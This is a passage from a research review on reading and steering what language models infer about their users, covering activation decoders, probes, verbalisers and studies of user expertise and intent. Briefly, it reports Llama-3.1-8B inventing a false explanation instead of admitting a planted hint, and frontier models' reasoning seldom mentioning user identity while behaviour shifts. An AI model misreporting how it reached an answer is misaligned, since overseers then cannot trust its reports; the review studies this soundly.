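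Suppose the follow-up asks what to wear to a friend's wedding. If the judge gives "female" a probability of 0.9 for a reply that recommends a dress and 0.5 for a vaguer one, then p(female) is the average, 0.7. But the model might recommend dresses to everyone, so Choi and colleagues also ask the follow-up with no information about the user, and count a belief only if p exceeds this baseline by more than 0.01. This threshold is low, so some of the beliefs they count may depend very little on information about the user.

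The follow-up request can also create the belief it is supposed to expose. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. In real conversations, where clues about the user are faint, this bias outweighs everything else. The researchers found two requests that worked for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model: a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and an obituary. They found none that worked for the 70-billion-parameter model or for any other trait, so their evidence about revealed beliefs in real conversations covers only gender in the smaller model.

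Holmov and colleagues treat the model's multiple-choice answers as its beliefs. By this measure, the default user of Llama-3.1-8B is male, European and middle-income, though the model is not very confident of any of these. In the stories, the default user is a woman. The two groups used different conversations, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that the model has one settled belief that every method would uncover.

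### Training a decoder on 80 traits

Choi and colleagues wanted to read such beliefs from the activations without sampling any replies. They needed many examples in which they already knew the belief, so they built SynthSys, a dataset based on 80 traits, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Every example pairs a system prompt (a background instruction to the chatbot) with a user message. In one, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks, "How many calories should I be eating per day?"

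They then discarded every pair in which the model's replies did not presuppose the intended value. This left 78,964 of 399,232 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 of 421,632 for Llama-3.1-70B. So even when the system prompt gave information about the user, the replies reflected it clearly enough to pass the filter only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. A decoder trained on the remaining pairs learns from clear-cut beliefs, which are less common in real conversations.

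The decoder follows the LatentQA method of Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. It starts as a copy of the model under study, with a small set of extra weights to train. Its input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question in plain English, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. The researchers replace the activations at the placeholders with those recorded from the original model, and train the decoder to give the answer that matches the revealed belief.

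They record activations only from the user's message, not the system prompt. The question about calories doesn't mention exercise, so the decoder has to rely on whatever information attention has carried over from the system prompt.

Choi and colleagues judge the decoder by the two requirements mentioned earlier. *Consistency* is how often the decoder's answer matches the revealed belief. To measure *control*, they edit the activations until the decoder's answer changes, for example from "female" to "male", and check how often the model's replies change to match.

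The decoders did well on consistency for the six traits that Choi and colleagues held out of training, including gender, age group and marital status. Decoders trained on all 80 traits also handled new formats better than linear probes trained on the same data. This comparison somewhat favours the decoders, because they received activations from the whole message, while the probes received only those from five tokens after the message.

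### Real conversations

Choi and colleagues tested the decoder on real conversations from a collection called PRISM, using only those for which the infobox and the obituary revealed the same gender. The decoder agreed with the participants' stated gender in 61% of cases and with the revealed belief in 73%. Asking Llama-3.1-8B directly gave the stated gender in 56% of cases. Neither 56% nor 61% is far above chance for a trait with two common values. The decoder predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on the participants' stated gender did.

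When the model's belief about the participant is correct, the decoder matches both the belief and the participant, or neither. So if the 61% and 73% figures come from the same conversations, the gap between them must come from those where the model was wrong. In these, the decoder matched the model's belief more often than the truth. A tool that only guessed people's gender from their writing would not be expected to do this unless it tended to make the same mistakes as the model.

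That exception is a real concern because the decoder is also a language model. It could roughly reconstruct the user's text from the activations and then draw its own conclusion about the user. Since the decoder is nearly a copy of the original model, its conclusion would probably be similar to the original model's.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues provides evidence against this explanation. They used the method from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to find which neurons lead the model to fill in a user's country in an infobox. For example, the model fills in "South Korea" for a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew. They selected 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea, and boosted each set while the model processed messages from users of other nationalities. As the boost grew, the model named the new country more often, and the decoder's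 answers followed fairly closely, although it had not been trained on such edits. The user's words stayed the same throughout, so a decoder that only reconstructed them would not have changed its answer.

The 70-billion-parameter model was harder to decode. Its decoder matched the participants' gender in 47% of PRISM conversations, about the same as always giving one answer. When the model was asked directly, its answers matched in only 26% of conversations with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. These low scores suggest that the model mostly declined to name a gender, so they are weak evidence about whether it had inferred one.

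### Why one layer is enough for reading but not for steering

Choi and colleagues built two main versions of the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B. One receives the residual stream from layer 15, about halfway up, and the other receives it from every layer. Both versions read the model's beliefs similarly well. But when the researchers edited the activations to change the decoder's answer, only edits made with the all-layer version reliably changed the model's replies. Edits made with the layer-15 version switched the decoder's answer from one gender to the other but changed the model's own output much less.

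Part of the reason is probably that other layers also hold copies of the information, while reading it requires only one good copy. When the model writes its reply, attention at every layer can draw on that layer's representation of the user's message, and the layers below 15 may still contain "female".

To find their edits, the researchers wrote a few questions with the desired answers, then changed the activations in 20 small steps, each in the direction that made those answers more probable. This procedure favors any change that alters the decoder's answer, including changes that the original model ignores. Because the step size was fixed, no single activation value could move by much more than about 0.06 in total, and editing every layer changed the activations far more overall than editing one.

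Two results suggest that the number of layers is not the whole explanation. Another version of the decoder received every layer's keys and values, which attention uses to pass information from one token to another. It read as well as the others but steered as badly as the one-layer version, even though its edits reached everything that later tokens could retrieve from the message.

Holmov and colleagues, however, steered successfully at a single layer. They compress the activations at the last token into a vector of 128 numbers and train a second map to write this vector into a copy of the model that has not received the conversation. The copy must give the same multiple-choice answers about the user as the original. Because the copy has no other information about the user, training favours a vector that the model can use. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with these vectors flipped 78% of answers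 about the user to the target. Difference-of-means steering on the raw activations, with an edit of the same size, flipped 21%, and random vectors flipped 13%.

The edits were not very specific: when Holmov and colleagues steered one trait, 37% of the answers about the other twelve traits changed too. They also measured the effects mainly through the model's answers to questions about the user, although they give examples of changes in ordinary replies, such as a story whose protagonist changes gender.

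Choi and colleagues found another gap between reading and steering when they tested a decoder trained on the original LatentQA data, which doesn't focus specifically on users. The decoder read traits from short self-descriptions almost perfectly, but it steered the same traits less well than the decoders trained on SynthSys.

### Putting activations into words

A decoder gives an answer without showing what the answer is based on. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) have the decoder answer from a short list of concepts that a person can inspect. An encoder compares the activations at each token with 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 that match best. The decoder receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder has to pick concepts that would be useful for many different questions, because it runs without access to the one being asked.

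The encoder and decoder first train together on web text, where the decoder uses the concepts that the encoder passes on to predict how a passage continues. The decoder then trains on 78 of the SynthSys traits, with gender and age held out. On gender and age, it was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder with access to the whole residual stream, if the first stage had used at least 36 million tokens of text. Replacing the encoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder gave poor results.

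The lists are sometimes hard to interpret. For a user described in the system prompt as a woman, the relevant concepts included words such as "her" and "girl". For a user with "male-pattern genetic predispositions", they included the names Jeff and Luis. An auditor can see why these led to the answer "male", but might not have guessed that answer from the concepts alone.

Since then, decoders have become more general and take less computing to train. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes decoders trained on about a million examples from a mix of tasks. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The training data for some newer decoders routinely includes questions about users. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a decoder for Qwen3.6-27B that receives the residual stream from every layer. User modelling makes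 up 37.5% of that decoder's training data.

More training doesn't necessarily make a decoder better at reading what the model has inferred. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a decoder can predict the continuation of a web page just by recovering the earlier text from the activations. Replacing web pages with reasoning that the model itself had written raised the decoder's score only from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance.

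*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also finds that an oracle's stated confidence under steering barely predicts whether its answer is right. An answer such as "the user is probably a beginner, 90% sure" therefore shouldn't count for more than the same answer without the number.

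Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with questions altogether. Working at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, they train two copies of a model together. The *verbaliser* V turns an activation vector h into a few short paragraphs of text. The *reconstructor* R receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error:

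loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbaliser must mention whatever the reconstructor needs. The formula doesn't require readable English, so both copies first train on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions also mentioned traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that one could infer from the conversation.

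Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language, possibly because the model had made a mistaken inference about the user. In one such conversation, the descriptions of the model's internal representations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and well before the reply began. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language.

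This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They interpret the descriptions as evidence that the model fixated on the user's supposed native language. But the faulty data could also have taught the model to recognise translated prose and prepare a reply in the source language, without forming any view of the user, and the descriptions don't clearly show which of the two happened.

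The verbaliser's descriptions also contain invented details. Its description of a text about Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. By that standard, "the user works in healthcare", repeated over several tokens, would be more trustworthy than a single mention of a paediatric nurse.

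They still think verbalisers have an advantage over decoders that answer questions. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the question itself suggests Russian, so a decoder can give a plausible answer without much support from the activations. A verbaliser can mention Russian without being given that hint. In their own tests of question-answering decoders, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%.

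### When asking the model is as good

A researcher can also ask the chatbot about the user's traits. This requires no training or access to activations, and it often works. Choi and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions in particular worked well with Llama-3.1-8B. When users described themselves in ways that made their country, occupation or religion easy to guess, even an open-ended question did better than decoders that had not been trained on the tested traits. When the clues are plain and the traits uncontroversial, reading activations adds little.

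Asking the model did worse for gender, which chatbots may be reluctant to guess, and much worse with the larger model. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. They attribute the smaller model's good results to training that had not thoroughly taught it to refuse.

A model may also give a false account of what it is doing. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for prime numbers it did not know, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the message as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever mathematical explanation. Decoders reading its activations revealed the hint far more often. The experiment did not test user traits, but a model that misreports how it got a number might also misreport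 what it has assumed about a person.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a follow-up question lets the model process the whole conversation again and combine clues that played no part in its earlier reply. The answer may be a reasonable guess about the user but wrong about what shaped that reply. The reading probes on Llama-2-Chat have the same weakness because they also use activations taken after a prompt about the user.

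Models also don't reliably mention the user in their written reasoning. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude models the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 real and invented people, one at a time, and compared the models' behaviour on tasks unrelated to the user. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people.

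The identities also affected the tasks, though the effects were small on average and larger for some people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 percentage points. Yet across the main experiments, the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. For Sonnet, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

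They then compared 24 models from several companies, again with Askell as the user. GLM-4.6, one of the earlier models, mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed with the user.

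## Can a model's estimate of a user's expertise be read out?

The probes on Llama-2-Chat estimated a user's education, not their expertise in a given subject. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for expertise in three small open chat models: Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

### The expertise direction

To find the expertise direction, e, researchers wrote two sets of first-person statements that would fit any profession. A typical expert statement is "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and a typical novice one is "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". For each statement, they averaged the activations over all tokens at a middle layer. They then subtracted the novice mean from the expert mean to get e.

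To score a new prompt, they take the activation h at its last token and project it onto this direction:

E = h · e / ‖e‖

In the earlier toy model, e is (1, −0.5) and its length ‖e‖ is about 1.12. The average expert scores 1.12, the average novice scores 0, and the user whose message produced (2, 1) scores 1.34. Scores are comparable only within a model, since the same set of résumés scored around 67 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.16 in Llama-3-8B.

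Fuentes and Mueller tested the score on questions about work. For each of 20 common occupations from US labour statistics, they had GPT-5 write 100 questions, 25 for each of four career stages from newcomer to veteran. After each question they added a sentence such as "For reference, I am a developer", naming either the relevant profession or one of three chosen at random from unrelated fields. In nearly every occupation, the score was higher with the relevant profession.

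The irrelevant versions also name a profession, so mentioning a job isn't enough to raise the score. But the score might rise because the added sentence fits the topic of the question. A useful control would have been "My flatmate is a developer", which fits a programming question equally well but says little about the user's own skill.

A harder test would be whether the score rises across the four career stages when users don't describe themselves, but the paper doesn't report this. A rise would still need careful interpretation, because the questions differ in subject as well as difficulty. The new developer asks how to resolve merge conflicts, and the veteran asks about succession planning.

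### Steering and reading level

To find out whether the direction affects replies, Fuentes and Mueller added multiples of e to the activations and measured the reading level of the output. Their measure averages two standard formulas. Both use sentence length, but one also uses word length, while the other uses the share of words outside a list familiar to ten-year-olds. On 64 texts, each available at three levels of difficulty for learners of English, the average score rose with difficulty, from 8.8 to 10.0 to 10.7.

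Adding e raised the reading level of replies from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and subtracting it lowered the level, by amounts that varied with the occupation. But a reply can use harder words without giving more expert content. In one example, a developer asks Gemma-2-2B how to read other people's code, and the reply steered towards expertise advises the developer to first get a solid grasp of fundamental concepts such as data structures.

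The steering was also very strong. By the definition of e, the average expert statement scores ‖e‖ more than the average novice statement. Fuentes and Mueller added 5e, which raises the score by five times that gap. In the toy model, this would move the user from 1.34 to 6.93, while the average expert scores 1.12. They chose these strengths by comparing reading level and fluency on a subset of the questions, and they don't report steering with random vectors of the same size. The experiment shows that a large push along this direction can change the style of a reply, but not how much the differences between real users' messages matter.

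The base models, which had not yet been trained to chat, already gave higher scores to users who named a relevant occupation. Chat training left the order of the user groups mostly unchanged, but it widened the differences in reading level between replies to adults and children, and between replies to graduates and people who never went to college. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that the models learn during chat training to respond according to expertise, which would fit the idea that human ratings reward replies tailored to the user.

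### The hiring test

If the direction represents competence in general, it should also affect judgements about other people. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, each in four versions with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The models had to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should be hired. The table shows how often they answered yes.

| Model | Unsteered | Expertise added | Expertise subtracted |
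|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.6% | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3% | 98.9% | 41.2% |

Only Gemma-2-2B shows a clear effect in both directions. Llama-3-8B accepted nearly everyone to begin with, so its acceptance rate could rise only slightly. Gemma-2-9B's rate could have risen much more, but it didn't change.

The unsteered scores explain the decisions poorly. Accepted candidates averaged 35.07 and rejected ones 34.84 in Gemma-2-2B, and 67.46 and 67.09 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates scored slightly higher, although subtracting the direction cut the model's hiring rate by more than half. Steering with a direction can therefore change a model's decisions substantially even if the direction explains little of its unsteered behavior.

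It is also doubtful that the direction is specific to expertise. Fuentes and Mueller made similar directions for other qualities that employers like, including leadership, motivation and collaboration, and most of these pointed much the same way. The direction for experience, which one would expect to be close to expertise, was among the exceptions. Adding the direction for either collaboration or adaptability raised Llama-3-8B's hiring rate to 100%. Perhaps the expertise direction partly captures a favourable impression of a worker, since the expert statements used to make it also sound more confident than the others.

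Fuentes and Mueller derived a second direction from résumés themselves, pairing 20 that suited a job with 20 from other fields and taking the difference in activations. Subtracting this direction cut Llama-3-8B's hiring rate to 2.7%, but adding it to Gemma-2-2B raised the rate only from 48.9% to 50.7%. They had picked the layer and token position where the direction most favoured "Yes" over "No" on 20 of the IT prompts, so some effect on hiring is unsurprising.

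The candidate in this test is not the user. If the same direction represents competence for both, it represents the competence of whoever the text describes. A high score in a chat could then reflect the competence of the user's boss or of the person who wrote a document the user pasted in.

### Do demographic details shift the score?

The paper's main claim is that a user's gender, race or income changes the expertise score even where the replies differ little. Fuentes and Mueller tested this by adding sentences such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to the work questions, with or without mentioning a relevant profession. Two checks mostly gave the expected results. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and college graduates scored higher than people without a college education in two.

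The results for race follow no obvious stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. In the same model, white men scored considerably lower than other groups when race and gender were combined. Adding a relevant profession reduced the differences in two models but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

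Wording could produce some of these differences in score. Gemma-2-2B's scores separate "White" and "Black", which are also ordinary colour words, from "Hispanic" and "Asian", which are not. Changing any word changes the activations, so some difference in score is almost guaranteed. Repeating the same sentence after 2,000 questions makes the difference look more certain but doesn't rule out an effect of phrasing. Testing several paraphrases of each description would help, and Fuentes and Mueller acknowledge that they relied on a few fixed templates.

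The statistical support is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Alongside its main results, the paper reports that differences by gender and race were not significant. It does report significant differences within particular occupations, but 20 occupations and three models give 60 comparisons for gender alone, and about three of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. For the hiring test, the paper says that the internal signals differ between demographic groups, but its detailed results show no significant differences in hiring rates or scores. Gemma-2-2B's average scores for the four groups were all between 34.91 and 35.07.

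The evidence is strongest for income, but replies also differ by income, with users who said they had a high income receiving more complex answers in most occupations. In Gemma-2-9B, the internal expertise score seems to go the other way, with low-income users scoring high. If so, the score can't explain why that model gives them simpler replies. The findings are a good reason to check internal scores as well as replies when auditing a model for bias, but they don't establish that these models have a hidden tendency to rate women or Black users as less competent.

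### Python novices and experts

Fuentes and Mueller mostly had users state their background. A small informal project on Gemma-2-9B tried to detect programming skill when users don't mention it. ChatGPT wrote 400 requests for Python help, half as a novice and half as an expert, under instructions not to describe the user's experience. A linear probe at layer 16 classified 88.3% of the held-out requests correctly. On a separate set of 20 requests, the probe classified all 20 correctly, and the model classified 16 correctly when asked.

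With only about 80 held-out requests, the margin of error on the 88.3% is around seven percentage points. A bigger worry is that the probe may not have learned to detect expertise. With complete confidence, it classified a string of punctuation as written by an expert. Probes were also highly accurate at the first layers, where the model has hardly begun to combine information from different words. The project's author suspected that the probes were using patterns in ChatGPT's writing, such as the length of a request or words it tends to use when writing as a novice.

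The probe did poorly in conversations with several messages, where one technical question could switch its prediction from a confident "novice" to a confident "expert". Steering the model with the probe made replies to a supposed novice less wordy, and one reply mentioned a more advanced algorithm. But when the user asked for help with either a simple or a more complex way to speed up a program, the model chose the simple one at every steering strength, even 310 times the probe's weights.

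This steering failure doesn't show that the model's estimate of the user's expertise was hard to change. An earlier message had explicitly told the model to treat the user as a beginner, and steering at the last token left that instruction in the context, where it could still affect the answer. The probe was also trained on the base version of Gemma but used on the chat version, which may represent users differently.

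### Declared and measured expertise

In both projects, "expert" means that someone claimed to be an expert or that a language model wrote like one. Neither project tested a person's actual ability. Chess models are an exception because players' ratings come from game results. But every move reveals something about a player's skill, whereas a user's question may reveal very little about their expertise.

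Studies with real users often rely on self-ratings as well. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, had 40 students use a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their expertise for each of 1,270 queries and took a short quiz after each task. The quiz scores measure competence, but imperfectly, because they also reflect whatever the students had just learned from the chatbot.

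Park and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 predict the self-ratings from each query's text, the typing rhythm and ten rated queries by the same student. On a five-point scale, the predictions were off by 0.40 on average, or 0.49 without the typing data. The best earlier method was off by 1.16, but that is a weak baseline. Students rated themselves as novices on 651 of the queries, so a program that always answered "novice" would be off by only 0.95 and beat every earlier method. The ten rated queries also show how a student tends to rate themselves, which GPT-4.1 could use without judging the student's skill.

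Real queries may contain few signs of expertise. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated 1,198 queries to a company's software assistant as 0 (novice), 1 (intermediate) or 2 (expert). Queries from intermediate users averaged 0.43 and those from experts averaged 0.53. The difference was statistically significant, but the experts' average still fell between novice and intermediate. Experts used more of the product's technical terms, but still averaged only about one term per five queries.

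Li and colleagues also had 13 people answer certification exam questions with the assistant's help. On questions where they used its ordinary version, novices scored 49%, intermediate users 56% and experts 68%. This suggests that declared expertise reflects real differences in skill, but each group had only four or five people, and the assistant's help probably narrowed the gaps.

Larger collections of text don't remove the problem. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) has seven language models estimate office workers' knowledge from their Slack messages. The estimates differed from the self-ratings of 27 workers by 21 to 33 points on a 100-point scale, and beyond a minimum amount, more messages didn't reliably improve them. Some of the difference may come from errors in the self-ratings. *ProfiLLM* (2025) compares a chatbot's estimates of users' knowledge of IT security with questionnaire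 results, but only five of its users were human. Both studies had models judge the text and did not read the models' activations.

### Checks against real scores

The best evidence that a model's internal numbers can predict a writer's measured ability comes from children's essays. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) used a British study of people born in one week of 1958. At age 11, they wrote about 250 words on what their lives would be like at 25 and took tests of reading, mathematics and reasoning. An OpenAI model turned each essay into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the text. Using the embeddings and several hundred measures of vocabulary, spelling and style, Wolfram predicted 59% of the variance in reading scores, 55% in mathematics and 37% in non-verbal ability among children left out of the training data. Their teachers'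 ratings predicted 57%, 57% and 45%.

The embeddings alone predicted almost as well as all the measures together, and the full set often did five to ten times better than essay length. Here the label comes from a separate test, so the predictor can't succeed just by judging the essay as a marker would.

But an essay about one's future life contains hardly any mathematics, so the prediction must depend on traits that correlate with mathematical skill, such as general ability, schooling or family background. A probe could likewise predict users' scores on a statistics test even if the model doesn't represent their knowledge of statistics. An embedding model also doesn't reply to anyone, so the result doesn't show whether a chatbot forms such an estimate or acts on it.

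Results for language proficiency are less encouraging. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on seven embedding models to predict the proficiency level of 6,049 texts by language learners, taken from nine collections in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their wording baseline used only text length, average sentence length and average word length.

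| Test texts | Probes, average | Wording baseline |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collections as the training texts | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 |

The probes' advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043 on new collections. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had mostly learned features of each collection, such as its topics and language. The labels probably also contributed to the drop, because the same label may not have meant the same thing in every collection. Some collections used several raters per text, while one used the level of the learner's course.

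Probes do better when the writers are more alike. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, used probes to predict human marks for American students' essays, each time testing on an assignment left out of training. Their best model reached an agreement of 0.654 on the same kind of scale. This figure is too high by an unknown amount, because they trained a separate probe for each attention head (one of their models has 1,024) and reported the head that did best on the test essays. They had also asked the model to evaluate each essay, and the probes got worse when they removed both that request and the assignment from the prompt. At least part of what the probes detected was therefore a grade that the model computed on request and might not compute in an ordinary chat.

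Tutoring comes closer to the situation of a chatbot's user. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a student's next answer will be correct. They prompt the model to describe the student's ability in one word, and take the score it gives to "GOOD" minus the score it gives to "BAD" as the ability θ. They get the difficulty d of the next question in the same way, from "HARD" and "EASY". Then

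p(correct) = sigmoid(α(θ − d))

where α sets how much the gap between ability and difficulty matters. With α = 1, a student whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and one unit below, 27%.

On real tutoring dialogues, the prediction ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 65% of the time (chance is 50%). On dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the student, the figure was 77%. The two sets also differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason for caution about results from simulated users. Huang and colleagues trained the model for this task and read θ from its output, so the 65% indicates what a model can learn to extract from a dialogue, while an ordinary chatbot may not make the estimate at all.

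*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probes untrained activations in six open models for the misconception behind a wrong answer to a maths question. The input contains only the question, with or without the wrong answer, and nothing written by a student, so the probes test what information the models encode about typical mistakes.

### A test that would settle more

No one seems to have published a comparison of readings from a chat model's activations with its users' scores on a separate knowledge test. Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit about 320 people and test them in two subjects, such as statistics and nutrition, before they use the chatbot. With that many people, a correlation of 0.3 between readings and test scores would have a margin of error of about 0.1. Recruiting more people would reduce that margin much more than collecting more messages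 from each person.

Everyone would then work on the same problems with an open model, in their own words and without describing their background. If people chose their own problems, a probe could do well just by learning which topics experts ask about. The researchers would choose the layer and token position using one group of participants, then test the probe on other people working on different problems.

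Wolfram's results show why participants need scores in two subjects, statistics and nutrition. A reading of statistical expertise should predict the statistics score better than the nutrition score; otherwise, it may only reflect general education. It should also improve on a wording baseline, the participants' self-ratings and the model's answer when asked directly.

The most informative participants would be those whose writing is misleading, such as a statistician who types in careless fragments or a beginner who copies terms from a textbook. Raters who don't know the test scores could judge how much knowledge each reply assumes. If the statistician is read as a beginner and the reply explains what an average is, the reading may still be right about the model, as with the cardiologist. If the reply assumes advanced knowledge, the reading is probably wrong about both the model and the statistician.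 Researchers could then steer the activations, keeping each change within the differences found between real participants, which the experiments with 5e did not do.

An easier first step would be to run the queries that Park and colleagues collected through an open model and compare the readings with the students' quiz scores. With 40 students, a correlation of 0.3 would have a margin of error of about 0.28, so only a fairly strong relationship would be clearly detectable.

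## Can a model's reading of what the user wants be read out?

Suppose someone sends a chatbot a script that scans a company's network for weak points, with the message "Finally got this working." Researchers who study "intent" might ask what the person wants from the reply, such as praise or a list of bugs. They might also ask whether the request is harmful, meaning that a safety policy would forbid helping with it. Or they might ask about the person's purpose, since both the company's security staff and someone planning to break in could use the scan.

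Whether a request is harmful can differ from whether the user means harm. A novelist who asks how a poison works may be making a request that a policy forbids, without meaning anyone harm. A stalker may mean harm when asking for a gym's opening hours, but the request itself is harmless. A probe for harmful requests could classify both messages correctly without detecting what either person intends.

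### Recognition or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether a model's activations distinguish users who want something they made to be admired from users who want it criticised. The messages in each pair end identically, for instance with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," so only an earlier clause shows which response the user wants. One user says that they rarely show their work but are proud of this piece, and the other asks for bluntness and wants to hear about flaws before publishing.

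Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of phrasing each wish. Kwon trained the probe on activations from just before the reply, using seven of the eight pairs of phrasings, and tested it on the remaining pair. A baseline that counted words scored 0.48 on the unseen phrasings, which is about chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. In a control where the probe could rely on familiar wording, it scored 1.00 at every layer. Recognising the same wish in new words evidently takes more processing than recognising familiar words, which takes very little.

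The probe also reached 1.00 in five other models with up to 14 billion parameters. It scored 0.99 in the base versions of two models, so the representation doesn't depend on chat training.

The probe might detect instructions in general, because only the users who want criticism give one. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which the other users also give an instruction, such as asking the model to just celebrate with them. The probe still scored at least 0.89 in all four models tested, compared with 0.69 for the wording baseline.

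These users more or less say what they want, and a model has to process that to reply sensibly, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. Word counts can't link "flaws" to "critique" if only one of them appears in the training data, but a simple program that accounted for synonyms might do nearly as well as the probe. Kwon doesn't report that comparison.

In a harder version, the users never state a wish. One mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother, and the other mentions that it is going in their portfolio. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for the wording baseline. Because birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, Kwon wrote more messages that varied warmth and wish separately. A probe trained on the warm messages scored 0.83 on the neutral ones in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, so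 much of what the Llama probe had learned was tied to the kind of situation.

Kwon also tested a contrast between users who want sympathy for a problem and users who want it solved, again with messages that didn't state the wish. The probe scored 0.71 to 0.86, against 0.57 for word counts. These scores are more believable estimates of what a probe might achieve on ordinary messages, although Kwon wrote these messages too and no user reported what they had wanted.

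### Representing a wish and acting on it

A model can represent what the user wants without acting on it. Kwon counted a reply as honouring the wish for recognition if it didn't offer feedback. Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish in 65% of cases, although the probe could read it perfectly. In the other cases it gave unrequested advice, such as offering to comment on a short story that the user was only sharing. When Kwon steered the model towards recognition at layer 30, using the probe's direction, the rate rose to 98%. Three people who rated a sample of the replies without knowing which were steered saw much the same change.

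| Model | Wish honoured, unsteered | Wish honoured, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The last three models had little room to improve. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B did what the user wanted more often than Qwen2.5-14B. Some models may offer feedback more readily than others, regardless of what they infer about the user.

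In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the rate at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Kwon concludes that the model represents the wish several layers before it affects the reply. Bajwa and Poesio found the opposite order for sycophancy and high stakes. Kwon concedes that the same delay might appear for wishes that a model does act on, which nobody has checked.

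The steering results need some discounting. Kwon compared the learned direction with 48 random ones of the same size, on 24 messages. Each direction's score was how many more replies contained feedback when the push went towards criticism than when it went towards recognition. The learned direction scored 14 in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, narrowly beating the best random directions, which scored 13 and 15. For the contrast between sympathy and solutions, the learned direction failed this test.

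The replies were also very short. When Kwon let Qwen2.5-3B write 100 tokens instead of 45, the number of steered replies that offered feedback rose from 3 to 17 out of 24. Steering had mostly delayed the feedback in this model, but its effect lasted in Qwen2.5-7B.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents the user's wish or just suppresses feedback. With the same steering, models gave criticism less often even to users who had explicitly asked for it. The rate fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon argues that the direction does more than suppress feedback, because it is almost perpendicular to one fitted to replies with and without feedback. But two nearly perpendicular directions can both suppress feedback, so the angle doesn't show that this one does anything more.

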